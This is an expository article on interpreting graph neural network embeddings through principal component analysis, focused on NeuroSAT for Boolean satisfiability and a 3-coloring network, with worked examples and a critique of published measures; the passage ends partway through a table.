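# Reading concepts from the principal components of a graph neural network's embeddings

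## Graph neural networks, their embeddings and the problems they solve

A graph neural network (GNN) is a neural network that takes a graph as input. A graph is a set of nodes and a set of edges, each of which joins two nodes. The network keeps a vector of numbers for each node, called the node's embedding, and updates it over several rounds using the embeddings of the node's neighbors. Researchers have trained GNNs on several standard problems in computer science. Boolean satisfiability is the problem of deciding whether some choice of truth values makes a logical formula true. In 3-coloring, each node of a graph must receive one of three colors so that no edge joins two nodes of the same color. The maximum-clique problem is to find the largest set of nodes in which every pair shares an edge, and the shortest-path problem is to find the shortest route between two nodes.

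A trained network gives an answer without showing how it got there. Several research groups have looked for the principal components of its embeddings, which are the directions in the high-dimensional latent space along which the embeddings vary most. One or two of these directions often account for nearly all the variation, and a node's position along them tends to match some quantity that human designers of algorithms already use. Shoham, Cohen and colleagues (2024) reported such matches in *Concept Learning in the Wild* for NeuroSAT, a satisfiability network that Selsam, Lamm and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Learning a SAT Solver from Single-Bit Supervision*. The network may rely on the matching quantity to find its answer, or the quantity may appear in the embeddings only because of the way a GNN adds up information from neighbors.

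### Message passing

In a small example, a graph has four nodes, A, B, C and D, and the edges A–B, B–C, B–D and C–D. Every node starts with the number 1 and, in each round, adds its neighbors' numbers to its own.

| Round | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 6 | 12 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | 18 | 38 | 32 | 32 |

After one round, each node's number is one plus its degree (its number of neighbors), although the rule contains no instruction to count. Information travels only one edge per round. If A starts at 2 instead of 1, C still has 3 after the first round. The change reaches C through B in the second round, when C has 11 instead of 10.

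C and D remain indistinguishable because they occupy interchangeable places in the graph. Trained GNNs share this limit. Tönshoff and Grohe (2025) note in *Learning from Algorithm Feedback* that a standard message-passing network cannot distinguish highly symmetric patterns.

A real GNN replaces the single numbers with vectors and the fixed rule with learned functions. If h_v(t) is the embedding of node v at round t, one round computes

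h_v(t+1) = U( h_v(t), Σ M(h_u(t)) ),

where the sum runs over the neighbors u of v. The function M turns a neighbor's embedding into a message, and U combines the summed messages with the node's own state. In NeuroSAT the embeddings have 128 entries, M is a small neural network, and U is an LSTM, a standard unit that carries a memory from one round to the next. (NeuroSAT has separate versions of M and U for its two types of node.) Training sets the weights inside M and U. All nodes of one type use the same weights, so a network trained on small graphs can run unchanged on much larger ones.

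Some GNNs, including NeuroSAT, apply the same update in every round. Selsam and colleagues trained NeuroSAT with 26 rounds, but it can run for any number, and harder problems need more. On satisfiable formulas with 200 variables, five times the largest size in training, it solved under 10 percent after 26 rounds and 25 percent after four times as many. In *Benchmarking Graph Neural Networks in Solving Hard Constraint Satisfaction Problems*, Skenderi, Buffoni and colleagues (2026) used two rounds per variable and concluded that performance degrades on larger problems if the number of rounds doesn't grow with problem size.

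Other GNNs have a few distinct layers, each with its own weights, and stop after the last. Tönshoff and Grohe's network has ten layers and runs once per formula. When a network instead repeats one update, the same function produces the embeddings of round 30 and round 300, so it is reasonable to compare them in the same coordinates. Distinct layers can each arrange their vectors differently, so a direction that tracks some quantity in layer two may not track it in layer three.

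### Satisfiability

Programs that solve satisfiability (SAT) problems usually take a formula as a list of clauses. A clause is a set of literals, and a literal is a variable or its negation. An assignment gives every variable the value True or False, and it satisfies the formula if every clause contains at least one true literal. Shoham and colleagues use this example with three variables:

F = (x₁ ∨ ¬x₂ ∨ x₃) ∧ (x₁ ∨ x₂ ∨ ¬x₃)

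The symbols ∨, ∧ and ¬ mean "or", "and" and "not". The first clause fails only when x₁ and x₃ are False and x₂ is True, and the second fails only when x₁ and x₂ are False and x₃ is True. The other six of the eight possible assignments satisfy F.

With n variables there are 2ⁿ assignments, and nobody knows an algorithm that is fast on every formula. SAT is NP-complete, so any problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly can be translated into a SAT formula. In hardware verification, planning and scheduling, engineers write their problem as a formula and run a SAT solver on it.

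NeuroSAT receives F as a graph with eight nodes, six for the literals and two for the clauses. Six edges join the clauses to their literals, and three edges of a different type join each variable to its negation. In each round, the clauses first update using messages from their literals. The literals then update using messages from their clauses and the embedding of their own negation.

All literals start with the same embedding, and their embeddings diverge because of their positions in the graph. x₁ receives messages from two clauses and ¬x₁ from none. The other four literals have identical embeddings however long the network runs, because exchanging x₂ with x₃, or negating both, only swaps the two clauses. The embeddings therefore give no reason to make x₂ true rather than false. This doesn't matter for F, because x₁ = True satisfies both clauses whatever the values of the other variables.

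Selsam and colleagues trained the network on formulas labeled only as satisfiable or unsatisfiable. Yet when it predicted that a new formula was satisfiable, they could almost always extract a satisfying assignment from the network's embeddings.

The difficulty of a random formula depends largely on its density c, the number of clauses m divided by the number of variables n. (For F, c is 2/3.) A random formula with three literals per clause consists of m clauses drawn at random from the 8·n(n−1)(n−2)/6 possible ones. For large n, nearly all such formulas are satisfiable when c is below about 4.26, and nearly none are when it is above.

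A rough calculation shows why there should be a threshold. Each random clause rules out one eighth of all assignments, so the expected number of satisfying assignments is 2ⁿ(7/8)^(cn). This number shrinks towards zero once c exceeds ln 2 / ln(8/7), about 5.19. The true threshold is lower because a small share of formulas with very many solutions raises the average.

In small formulas the change is gradual. Shoham and colleagues place it anywhere between densities of 4 and 6 for formulas with 10 to 40 variables, the sizes in NeuroSAT's training set. In large formulas, according to Skenderi and colleagues, the satisfying assignments break up into separate clusters from a density of about 3.86, which is below the threshold. To get satisfiable formulas at still higher densities, experimenters use planted instances, choosing a solution first and then drawing only clauses that it satisfies.

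*GraphBench* (2025), a collection of benchmarks for learning on graphs, describes current learned methods for SAT as either predicting satisfiability themselves or guiding a classical solver, which keeps its guarantee of a correct answer. On their own, learned methods still do worse than classical solvers. In Skenderi and colleagues' tests on formulas of up to 256 variables, a retrained NeuroSAT solved 84 percent of the satisfiable formulas with three literals per clause and 48 percent of those with four, while a classical local search solved almost 100 and 95 percent. Guidance looks more promising. The conference version of *Learning from Algorithm Feedback* (Tönshoff and Grohe, 2026) reports speedups of more than twofold in some cases, although the preprint shows no gain in running time for one strong solver, March, on unsatisfiable random formulas.

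Selsam and colleagues acknowledged from the start that NeuroSAT could not compete with the best solvers. They wanted to find out whether a network could learn to search without a built-in search procedure. They concluded that it could, but left open which procedure it had learned.

### Concepts in a solver

Many methods for explaining a neural network highlight parts of its input. For an image classifier, SHAP and Grad-CAM score pixels or regions by how much they contributed to the label. Concept-based methods look for features that recur across many images, such as the beak in pictures of birds. Both approaches suit tasks where the input already contains everything that matters.

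A solver also has a working memory, which holds its current attempt at a solution. Shoham and colleagues give three examples of quantities that a SAT algorithm might compute. The first, the number of variables that occur only once, depends only on the formula. The other two depend on both the formula and the current assignment: the number of clauses that the assignment fails to satisfy, and the number of clauses that would become unsatisfied if a given variable changed its value.

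The last of these is easy to see in F. When all three variables are True, each clause has two true literals, so changing x₁ to False would make neither clause false. If x₃ is then set to False, x₁ becomes the only true literal in the first clause, and changing it would make that clause false. The number of clauses that changing x₁ would make false, which Shoham and colleagues call its support, has gone from 0 to 1 although the formula is the same. Marking the important literals of F cannot express this, because the markings would have to change with the assignment.

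NeuroSAT starts every run from the same vectors and uses no randomness, so its memory at any round is a function of the formula. But that function is the solver's entire run up to that round, which is what we need to explain. A concept defined on the formula and the current assignment breaks the problem into parts that a person can follow. It is therefore useful to distinguish static concepts, which the input determines before the run begins, from state-dependent concepts, whose values can change from round to round.

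Shoham and colleagues take their definition of a concept from *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), which uses the term "static" slightly differently. Schut and colleagues studied AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself. They call a concept static if it concerns a single position and dynamic if it concerns a sequence of positions. Chess needs no separate working memory in Shoham and colleagues' sense, because the board and whose turn it is together hold everything relevant.

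For Schut and colleagues a concept is a unit of knowledge. Shoham and colleagues turn this into three conditions:

1. The concept contains information that is useful for solving the task.
2. Someone can teach it to a person or an algorithm, which can then use it on the task.
3. It is minimal, with redundant information removed.

The second condition can be tested directly. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) taught concepts from AlphaZero to four chess grandmasters and measured what they learned. With NeuroSAT, the concepts were taught to a simpler network instead.

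All three conditions can hold even if the network under study doesn't use the concept. Its embeddings could encode a quantity that would help any solver, and a pupil could learn that quantity and benefit from it, while the original network reaches its answers in another way. Showing that a network uses a concept requires different evidence, such as how its output changes when researchers alter its internal state.

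Researchers also differ in how they find concepts. Some choose a quantity in advance, compute its value for many inputs, and train a classifier to predict these labels from the embeddings. If the classifier succeeds, the embeddings contain that information, though it may be only a tiny part of what they contain. This method can't find quantities that nobody thought of. Other researchers work without labels, using an algorithm to find whatever stands out in the embeddings by a mathematical criterion, which for principal components is variance.

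*Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* used labels to show that many human chess concepts can be predicted from the activations of a network that had never seen a human game. It also factorized the activations without labels, and people could interpret several of the resulting factors.

Shoham and colleagues found their directions in NeuroSAT without labels, but they needed human knowledge to interpret them. They used their expertise in SAT algorithms to decide which quantities to compare with each component, and they describe this step as manual. The procedure therefore can't name a direction that tracks a concept nobody has proposed as a candidate.

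## How the principal components are computed and read

The directions come from principal component analysis (PCA), a standard statistical method. Its input is a table with one row per node and one column per entry of the embedding. For a formula with 1,000 variables, NeuroSAT's literals fill 2,000 rows and 128 columns at every round. The analysis then goes as follows:

1. Collect the embeddings h₁, …, h_N of the N nodes.
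2. Compute their mean m and subtract it from each one.
3. Form the covariance matrix S = (1/N) Σ (h_v − m)(h_v − m)ᵀ. Its diagonal holds the variance of each entry, and its other cells record how each pair of entries varies together.
4. Find the eigenvectors of S. These are the vectors a of length 1 for which Sa = λa, where the number λ is the eigenvalue.
5. Project each node onto the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues. The node's score on a is aᵀ(h_v − m), its position along that direction.
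6. Compare the scores with quantities that might explain them.

The variance of the scores along a direction a equals aᵀSa. *Principal component analysis* (Jolliffe and Cadima, 2016) shows that the unit vector a that maximizes this variance must satisfy the equation in step 4, and that the variance along it is λ. PC1 is therefore the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue. PC2 has the greatest variance among the directions whose scores are uncorrelated with those on PC1. The eigenvalues add up to the total variance of all the entries, so a component's explained variance is its eigenvalue divided by that sum.

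### Four literals in three dimensions

Suppose a network has only two variables, and its embeddings have three entries instead of 128.

| Literal | Embedding | Score on PC1 | Score on PC2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | (3, 1, 0) | 3 | 1 |
| ¬x₁ | (−3, 1, 0) | −3 | 1 |
| x₂ | (1, −1, 0) | 1 | −1 |
| ¬x₂ | (−1, −1, 0) | −1 | −1 |

The mean is zero, so there is nothing to subtract. The variance of the first entry is (9 + 9 + 1 + 1)/4 = 5, that of the second is 1 and that of the third is 0. The covariance of the first two entries is (3 − 3 − 1 + 1)/4 = 0, so S is diagonal, with 5, 1 and 0 on the diagonal, and its eigenvectors are the three axes. PC1 is the first axis and explains 5/6 of the variance, or 83 percent. PC2 is the second axis and explains the remaining 17 percent. The variance along any other direction is lower than along PC1. Halfway between the first two axes, for example, it is 3.

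The sign of the PC1 score separates each literal from its negation, which gives a consistent assignment in which x₁ and x₂ are True and their negations are False. PC2 separates the two variables from each other, regardless of negation.

The opposite assignment would have been just as good, because if a satisfies Sa = λa, so does −a, and the variance along both is the same. Two programs can therefore return PC1 with opposite signs for the same data, and someone has to decide which side to read as True, for example by checking which choice satisfies more clauses. Flipping the sign of PC1 doesn't change the size of a score, so x₁ is three times as far from zero as x₂ either way.

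### One set of axes for many rounds

Shoham and colleagues ran NeuroSAT for 500 rounds on every formula, so each formula has 500 covariance matrices. They average all of them. For a dataset D,

S_D = (1 / (500·|D|)) Σ_i Σ_F S_{F,i},

where S_{F,i} is the covariance matrix of the literal embeddings for formula F at round i. They do the same for the clause embeddings. One of their datasets has 2,000 formulas with densities from 3.75 to 4.25, so a million matrices go into its average. PC1 of the averaged matrix explains about 90 percent of the variance and PC2 about 8 percent. They chose to average because they regard a concept as a property of a whole distribution of formulas, and not of any single one.

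Shoham and colleagues' formula averages the rounds' covariance matrices. Each matrix measures spread around its own round's mean, so the average does not reflect a shift that all the embeddings make together between rounds. Suppose that the four literals above keep their positions relative to one another but all move by 10 along the third axis in the next round. Both rounds have the covariance matrix with diagonal 5, 1, 0, and so does the average. If we instead put all eight vectors in one table and subtract a single mean, the third entry has a variance of 25, so the third axis becomes PC1 and explains 81 percent of the variance. In general, when all rounds have equal weight, the covariance matrix of the combined table is the average of the separate matrices plus the covariance matrix of the rounds' means.

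The mean embedding, which the analysis subtracts, could matter for NeuroSAT. To decide whether a formula is satisfiable, the network computes a vote from each literal's embedding and averages the votes. If the vote were a linear function of the embedding, the decision would depend only on the mean embedding, but the vote is nonlinear, so the spread of the embeddings also affects the decision. The network could still store information about the whole formula in the mean, and a high explained variance doesn't rule this out.

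The formula also gives every round the same weight, so the 470 rounds after the 30th make up 94 percent of the average. Shoham and colleagues report that all the concepts are present by round 30, and that from then on NeuroSAT changes the values of fewer than two variables per round on average. PC1 and PC2 therefore mostly describe the network while it adjusts a nearly settled assignment.

A direction that matters only in the early rounds could easily go unnoticed. If every round had the same variance, the first 30 rounds would contribute 6 percent of the total. PC1 and PC2 leave about 2 percent of the total unexplained, so up to a third of the variation in those early rounds could lie in other directions. That share could be even larger, because the literals start with identical embeddings and the early rounds therefore probably contribute less than 6 percent.

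For GNN-GCP, a network that predicts whether a graph is 3-colorable, Shoham, Rika and Vilenchik (2025) instead computed a new 64 × 64 covariance matrix and pair of axes for each graph at each round (*From Black Box to Algorithmic Insight*). Late rounds therefore can't affect the plot of an early one. But the axes can turn or change sign between rounds, so a PC1 score of 2 may mean different things in two plots. If the two largest eigenvalues are equal, as they are for three equal clusters at the corners of an equilateral triangle, any two perpendicular directions in the plane of those two components can serve as PC1 and PC2. Cutoffs that apply to a whole dataset, like those for NeuroSAT, therefore need shared axes, but the main measurements on the coloring network are distances between nodes, which don't depend on the axes.

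High explained variance is also easier to reach when the axes have to fit only one graph, because the best two directions for that graph explain at least as much of its variance as two directions shared with other graphs. Some of the coloring graphs have only 45 vertices, so their centered embeddings span at most 44 dimensions. NeuroSAT's 98 percent is harder to reach, because the same two axes have to fit thousands of formulas over 500 rounds.

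### Keeping 16 of 128 entries

A principal component usually combines all the entries of the embedding. To test whether fewer entries would be enough, Shoham and colleagues kept the 16 largest entries of each component by absolute value and set the other 112 to zero. They repeated their comparisons with the truncated components and got largely similar results.

They call this sparse PCA, but the name usually refers to a different calculation. *Approximation Algorithms for Sparse Principal Component Analysis* (Chowdhury, Drineas and colleagues, 2020) defines it as finding the vector that maximizes aᵀSa among all vectors of length at most 1 with at most k nonzero entries. The limit on nonzero entries makes the problem NP-hard. There are about 10²⁰ ways to choose 16 entries out of 128, and truncation picks one without comparing it with any other.

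Truncation can keep the wrong entry even when there are only three. Suppose their variances are 5, 4 and 4, the second and third have a covariance of 3, and the first is uncorrelated with both. PC1 is then (0, 1, 1)/√2, with a variance of 7. Truncating PC1 to one entry keeps the second or the third, which has a variance of 4. The best choice is the first, which has a variance of 5 but zero weight in PC1.

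In *A Guide for Sparse PCA*, Guerra-Urzola, Van Deun and colleagues (2021) call dropping small weights ad hoc and repeat an older warning that it can mislead because other entries may approximate the data better. Chowdhury and colleagues knew of no guarantee for such methods that didn't rest on strong assumptions about the data, and they obtained one by applying a threshold to several leading eigenvectors together. Simplifying components by solving an optimization problem also loses some of the explained variance. In Jolliffe and Cadima's example, which uses air pressure at 1,008 points in the Northern Hemisphere, the ordinary first component explains 21 percent of the variance and the simplified one 17 percent.

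NeuroSAT's embeddings suit truncation because nearly all their variation lies along one direction. An entry with a sizable weight in PC1 is then close to a rescaled copy of the PC1 score. Sixteen such entries together should reproduce the score well, and a different sixteen might too. A good match therefore shows that a few entries are enough to recover the score, but not that the network doesn't use the others.

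### Matching scores to quantities

In ordinary uses of PCA, people can often tell what a component measures from its weights. Jolliffe and Cadima analyze nine measurements of 88 fossil teeth. All nine have weights of the same sign in PC1, so PC1 measures overall tooth size. In PC2, the three lengths have the opposite sign to the heights and widths, so PC2 measures shape. These readings rely on each column having a name, such as tooth width, which the entries of an embedding lack. Researchers therefore have to compute a candidate quantity for every node and check whether the nodes' scores on the component vary with it.

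A common check is Spearman's rank correlation, ρ, which replaces every value with its rank and then computes the ordinary correlation between the two sets of ranks. The result lies between −1 and 1 and equals 1 whenever the nodes have the same order on both quantities. Suppose five variables have supports of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, and their distances from zero on PC1 are 0.5, 2.4, 2.9, 3.1 and 3.2. The ordinary correlation is 0.86 because the distances level off, but ρ is 1.

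When there are no ties, ρ = 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of nodes and d is the difference between a node's two ranks. If two variables with neighboring ranks swap distances in this example, Σd² is 2 and ρ falls to 0.9. Nodes with equal values each get the average of their ranks.

Rank correlation misses relationships that rise on one side of zero and fall on the other. In the four-literal example, suppose x₁ has a support of 3 and x₂ a support of 1, and each literal has the support of its variable. The correlation between support and the PC1 score is 0, because each variable has one literal on either side of zero. If we ignore the sign of the score, the correlation is 1. This step isn't part of PCA, so the analyst has to think of it.

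Shoham and colleagues report the rank correlations in their coloring work as percentages, averaged over runs and usually over rounds. A value of 84 percent means that ρ averages 0.84, not that 84 percent of the vertices fit the pattern.

For NeuroSAT, Shoham and colleagues use a different measure for each quantity:

| Quantity | Measure of match |
|---|---|
| Truth value of a variable | Share of variables whose two literals fall on the same side of zero on PC1 (lower is better) |
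| Whether a clause has exactly one true literal | Share of such clauses with a positive PC1 score |
| Support | Share of cases with a given support whose PC1 score falls in the range for that support |
| Majority vote, which gives each variable the value that makes more of its occurrences true | Hamming distance between this assignment and the network's after one round, meaning the share of variables on which they differ |
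| Number of clauses that contain a variable | Share of variables that lie closest to the curve for their own count in the plane of PC1 and PC2 |

Some of these measures are easier to satisfy than they look. The measure for clauses leaves out clauses with two or three true literals, so a component that gave every clause a positive score would get 100 percent. The ranges for support overlap. In the dense formulas, a PC1 score of 2.7 falls in the ranges for supports of 1, 2 and 3, so all three percentages can be high even if the score doesn't distinguish these supports. The curves for the number of clauses classify the same variables they were derived from.

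### What a person has to supply

A program can carry out the first five steps on its own. Shoham and colleagues think it could also handle the regressions and rank correlations. They leave open how to automate the choice of datasets, comparison algorithms and candidate concepts, and they expect that a person will still have to name each concept.

Graziani, O'Mahony and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering Unique Concept Vectors through Latent Space Decomposition*, automate more of the process for image classifiers. They find directions with a calculation closely related to PCA, then rank them by how strongly the classifier's output responds to movement along each one, combined with how far the images lie along it. They don't rank by variance alone because a direction with high variance may not matter to the part of the network that makes the prediction. The studies of NeuroSAT and the coloring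 network rank directions by variance.

A single direction can also mix unrelated things. Graziani and colleagues found one for police vans that responded both to parts of vehicles and to dogs' paws, and they had to cluster the images to separate the two. After the clustering, a person looks at the images in each cluster and decides what they have in common.

Graziani and colleagues warn that users' expectations bias the analysis when they choose the concepts in advance. PCA avoids this bias when finding directions, but researchers can reintroduce it when they choose what to compare those directions with. In the coloring study, Shoham and colleagues explored a wide range of candidates and reported those that proved most relevant.

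In such a search, relationships between the candidate quantities are a greater difficulty than chance correlations. In a graph with 1,000 vertices, a randomly assigned quantity would usually have a rank correlation with the scores within about 0.06 of zero. But a variable that occurs in many clauses has more opportunities to be the only one satisfying a clause, so a component that follows support will also follow the number of clauses to some extent. To tell which it follows more closely, researchers have to consider both quantities and compare variables that occur equally often but differ in support.

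## NeuroSAT: what its two leading components line up with

Some of the matches that Shoham and colleagues report for NeuroSAT's leading components were almost inevitable because of how the network adds up messages, while others depend on what it learned in training. Telling them apart requires the exact update rule.

### The update rule and the training data

Let the matrix L hold the literals' embeddings, one per row, and the matrix C the clauses' embeddings. A third matrix, A, describes the formula. Its entry for a literal and a clause is 1 if the clause contains the literal and 0 otherwise. Selsam and colleagues define one round as two updates:

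C(t+1), C_h(t+1) = C_u( C_h(t), Aᵀ·L_msg(L(t)) )

L(t+1), L_h(t+1) = L_u( L_h(t), Flip(L(t)), A·C_msg(C(t+1)) )

L_msg and C_msg compute the messages. Multiplying by Aᵀ adds up the messages from the literals in each clause, and multiplying by A adds up the messages from the clauses that contain each literal. C_u and L_u are the LSTMs, which carry the extra vectors C_h and L_h from round to round. Flip swaps each literal's row with the row of its negation.

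The rule treats a literal and its negation alike, so swapping x₁ and ¬x₁ throughout a formula would swap their embeddings. The order of the variables and clauses has no effect either, so any difference between two literals' embeddings must come from the clauses.

Selsam and colleagues generated training formulas in pairs. They added random clauses one at a time, checking the formula with a conventional solver, until a clause made it unsatisfiable. Any assignment that satisfied the earlier clauses must make every literal of the last clause false, so negating one of those literals makes the formula satisfiable again and completes the pair. With 40 variables, a formula has almost 200 clauses, and the two versions differ in one literal out of about a thousand. A crude statistic such as the number of clauses therefore can't separate them.

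The training set contained millions of these formulas, each with 10 to 40 variables, and the labels did not include assignments, support or majorities. On new formulas with 40 variables, the trained network correctly classified 96 percent of the unsatisfiable ones and 73 percent of the satisfiable ones. Selsam and colleagues extracted a solution from its embeddings for 70 percent of the satisfiable formulas, nearly as many as it recognized. They concluded that NeuroSAT searches for a solution and predicts "satisfiable" only once it has found one.

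### Three sets of larger formulas

Shoham and colleagues' 500-round runs cover three datasets. All the formulas are satisfiable and have three literals per clause.

| Dataset | Formulas | Variables | Density | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPARSE | 2,800 | 500 to 2,000 | 0.5 to 1.6 | Random |
| DENSE | 2,000 | 500 to 2,000 | 3.75 to 4.25 | Random |
| PLANTED | 3,500 | 500 to 2,000 | 4.5 to 15.5 | Planted |

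The paper reports 100 formulas for each combination of size and density. This fits SPARSE and DENSE, but the 23 densities and four sizes listed for PLANTED would give 9,200 formulas instead of 3,500.

Selsam and colleagues varied the length of the clauses in the training data, with an average of a little over four literals. By their recipe, only about 35 percent of the clauses have exactly three. Shoham and colleagues describe the training data as having three literals per clause, and they chose random formulas to match. The smallest formulas in the three datasets also have more than 12 times as many variables as the largest in training. The formulas are therefore fairly different from those the network was trained on, and any concept that appears in them has carried over from training.

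Shoham and colleagues excluded formulas from practical applications and other structured problems from the datasets because NeuroSAT struggles with them. NeuroSAT does solve some small structured problems. Selsam and colleagues translated problems such as coloring and clique detection on ten-node graphs into SAT, and extracted solutions for 85 percent of the 4,888 satisfiable cases. Whether the same concepts appear in those runs is an open question.

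The measurements below come from the 2024 preprint. Vilenchik's *Publications* lists what appears to be its published version, *Concept learning for algorithmic reasoning*, a 2026 article in *Information Sciences*. The new title replaces "in the wild" with the narrower "Insights from SAT-solving GNNs".

### Truth values

Shoham and colleagues read a literal as True if its PC1 score is positive and False if it is negative, so a variable is contradictory when its two literals' scores have the same sign. Averaged over all rounds, 7.3 percent of variables are contradictory in SPARSE, 3.2 percent in DENSE and 2.0 percent in PLANTED. If the two signs were independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, the rate would be 50 percent. Shoham and colleagues resolve a contradiction by making the literal with the higher score True and the other False.

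They attribute the higher rate in SPARSE to variables that occur in only one form. If x occurs in some clauses but ¬x in none, no clause sends ¬x a message, and its embedding may end up on either side. In sparse formulas with a density of 1, about 35 percent of variables have exactly one literal missing. In DENSE fewer than 1 percent do, so most of the contradictions in DENSE must have another cause. In a plot of the literals after round 500, the contradictory variables all lie close to zero on PC1, where a small change in score is enough to reverse the sign.

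A variable that occurs in no clause must be contradictory. Its two literals start with the same embedding and receive only each other's, so they stay identical in every round. About 6 percent of the variables in SPARSE should occur in no clause, nearly as many as the reported contradictions. The same argument applies to two simplified versions of NeuroSAT, but their contradiction rates on these formulas are 3.4 and 4.3 percent, both below 6 percent. Shoham and colleagues therefore probably left such variables out of the count.

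A consistent assignment can still leave many clauses unsatisfied. In a formula with 1,000 variables and a density of 3.75, a random assignment fails to satisfy about 470 of the 3,750 clauses. The assignment that Shoham and colleagues read from PC1 after 500 rounds satisfied every clause in all the planted formulas and in all the random ones up to a density of 3.8. It did so in 67 percent of the random formulas at density 4.0, 48 percent at 4.1, 58 percent at 4.2 and 43 percent at 4.25. A direction unrelated to the truth values couldn't yield these solutions. The sign of PC1 is the best supported of the readings, because anyone can check the resulting assignment against the formula.

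Selsam and colleagues had already plotted the first two principal components for a formula with 40 variables, coloring each literal by its value in the solution the network eventually found. The colors were mixed until near the end of the run, when they separated into two clusters. This is compatible with the low contradiction rates, since an early assignment can be consistent and still differ from the final one.

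To extract a solution, Selsam and colleagues grouped the literal embeddings into two clusters and tried both ways of labeling one True and the other False. The votes from which the network computes its prediction were less reliable, since they revealed the solution only when the voting function happened to preserve the separation between the clusters.

Selsam and colleagues trained a second network with the same architecture on data in which every unsatisfiable formula contained one of three small sets of contradictory clauses. In that network, the literals involved in the contradiction formed their own cluster 98 percent of the time. The arrangement by truth value therefore depends on NeuroSAT's training as well as its update rule.

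### The majority vote after one round

Many SAT heuristics start from the majority vote, which makes a variable True in a tie, because no other assignment makes more occurrences of literals true. Consider a formula G with four variables and five clauses:

G = (x₁ ∨ ¬x₂ ∨ ¬x₃) ∧ (x₁ ∨ ¬x₃ ∨ ¬x₄) ∧ (x₂ ∨ x₃ ∨ ¬x₄) ∧ (¬x₁ ∨ x₂ ∨ x₃) ∧ (¬x₂ ∨ ¬x₃ ∨ x₄)

x₁ occurs twice and ¬x₁ once, so the majority vote makes x₁ True. x₂ and ¬x₂ occur twice each, and the rule for ties makes x₂ True. x₃ and x₄ become False because their negations are more frequent. This assignment makes 9 of the 15 occurrences true and happens to satisfy all five clauses.

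In all three datasets, Shoham and colleagues find that the assignment on PC1 after the first round is the majority vote, with an average Hamming distance of 0.0. They conclude that NeuroSAT starts from the majority vote. But the update rule nearly guarantees this result:

1. Selsam and colleagues give all the literals one learned starting vector and all the clauses another, and set the extra LSTM vectors to zero.
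2. In the first update, each clause adds up three identical messages. All the clauses therefore get the same new embedding.
3. Each literal then receives the common starting vector from its negation. If d clauses contain the literal, it also receives d copies of the same clause message.
4. Its new embedding is therefore g(d), where g is the same function for every literal.

After one round, the eight literals of G have only three different embeddings, one for each number of occurrences. ¬x₃ occurs three times; x₁, x₂, ¬x₂, x₃ and ¬x₄ occur twice; and ¬x₁ and x₄ occur once. At this point the network can't distinguish literals that occur equally often, whatever it has learned.

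If the PC1 score rises with d, the literal with the larger score occurs more often, and making it True gives the majority vote. An untrained network with the same update rule would also give this result if its scores rose with d. Shoham and colleagues report no comparison with an untrained network.

At a density of 4, about 12 percent of variables occur equally often in positive and negated form, and their two literals have identical embeddings after one round. The distance can be exactly zero only if the comparison breaks these ties in the same way as the majority vote or leaves them out.

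The update rule doesn't guarantee that the scores rise with d, so the full PC1's correct ordering from the first round is learned. PC1 mostly reflects later rounds and could have ordered the first round's embeddings differently, as it does when truncated to 16 entries. The truncated PC1's distance from the majority vote is 0.14 in SPARSE, 0.20 in DENSE and 0.17 in PLANTED. Its score still depends only on d, so apart from ties, the disagreements must come from values of d at which the score doesn't rise.

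From the second round on, a literal's embedding also depends on how often its negation occurs and on the literals it shares clauses with. In a dense formula with 1,500 variables, it can depend on most of the formula after about four rounds. Even then, message passing is limited in what it can distinguish. Researchers describe these limits with the Weisfeiler–Leman test, which repeatedly relabels each node according to its neighbors' labels. *On the Expressive Power of GNNs for Boolean Satisfiability* proves that even the full hierarchy of stronger versions of this test can't, in general, distinguish satisfiable formulas from unsatisfiable ones.

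### Support in the clauses

A variable supports a clause if its literal is the only true one in the clause. In G, all the clauses are true when all four variables are True. Changing x₃ to False keeps them all true but changes which variables support them.

| Variable | Clauses that contain it | Support when all are True | Support after x₃ becomes False |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| x₂ | 4 | 0 | 2 |
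| x₃ | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| x₄ | 3 | 1 | 0 |

When all the variables are True, x₁ supports the first two clauses because it is the only true literal in each. Changing x₃ to False makes ¬x₃ true in both, so x₁ no longer supports either. x₂ now supports the third and fourth clauses, where x₃ was the other true literal. x₃ occurs in the most clauses but supports none of them in either case.

Shoham and colleagues treat support as a measure of confidence in a variable's value. Suppose a variable supports s clauses but has the wrong value. Correcting it makes all s clauses false, and repairing them may require changing s other variables. An assignment close to a solution is unlikely to contain that many errors, so a variable with high support probably has the right value.

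They first look for support in the clause embeddings. Averaged over all rounds, 61 percent of clauses with exactly one true literal have a positive score on the clause PC1 in SPARSE, 89 percent in DENSE and 97 percent in PLANTED. Because PCA centers the scores on zero, about half of all clauses would typically have a positive score even if the scores were unrelated to support, so the match in SPARSE is weak. The matches in DENSE and PLANTED are much stronger, although the measure leaves out clauses with two or three true literals.

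The paper attributes the low figure for SPARSE to the low density. With a random assignment, a variable occurs in 3c clauses on average and supports an eighth of them. Its expected support, 3c/8, exceeds 1 only when c is greater than 8/3, well above the densities in SPARSE. This explains why few variables have much support, but not why the network should mark supported clauses less clearly, because a random assignment gives 3/8 of all clauses exactly one true literal at any density. Support may matter so little in such easy formulas that the network can solve them without computing it accurately.

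### Support in the variables

A literal could compute its variable's support from the clause embeddings. In each round, a literal adds up the messages from its clauses. If each message indicates whether the clause has exactly one true literal, a true literal can get the support by counting the clauses that do, because it must be the one true literal in each of them. A false literal can't count support this way, but Flip gives it the embedding of its negation, which could contain the count.

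Shoham and colleagues find that literals lie farther from zero on PC1 when their variables have more support. In successful runs, they give these ranges for the distance from zero, along with the share of cases that fall within them:

| Support | Distance in SPARSE | Share | Distance in DENSE | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 2.0 | 94% | 0 to 1.5 | 81% |
| 1 | 2.1 to 3.3 | 80% | 1.6 to 2.8 | 76% |
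| 2 | 2.7 to 3.5 | 86% | 2.4 to 3.0 | 84% |
| 3 | 3.0 to 3.7 | 80% | 2.6 to 3.2 | 92% |

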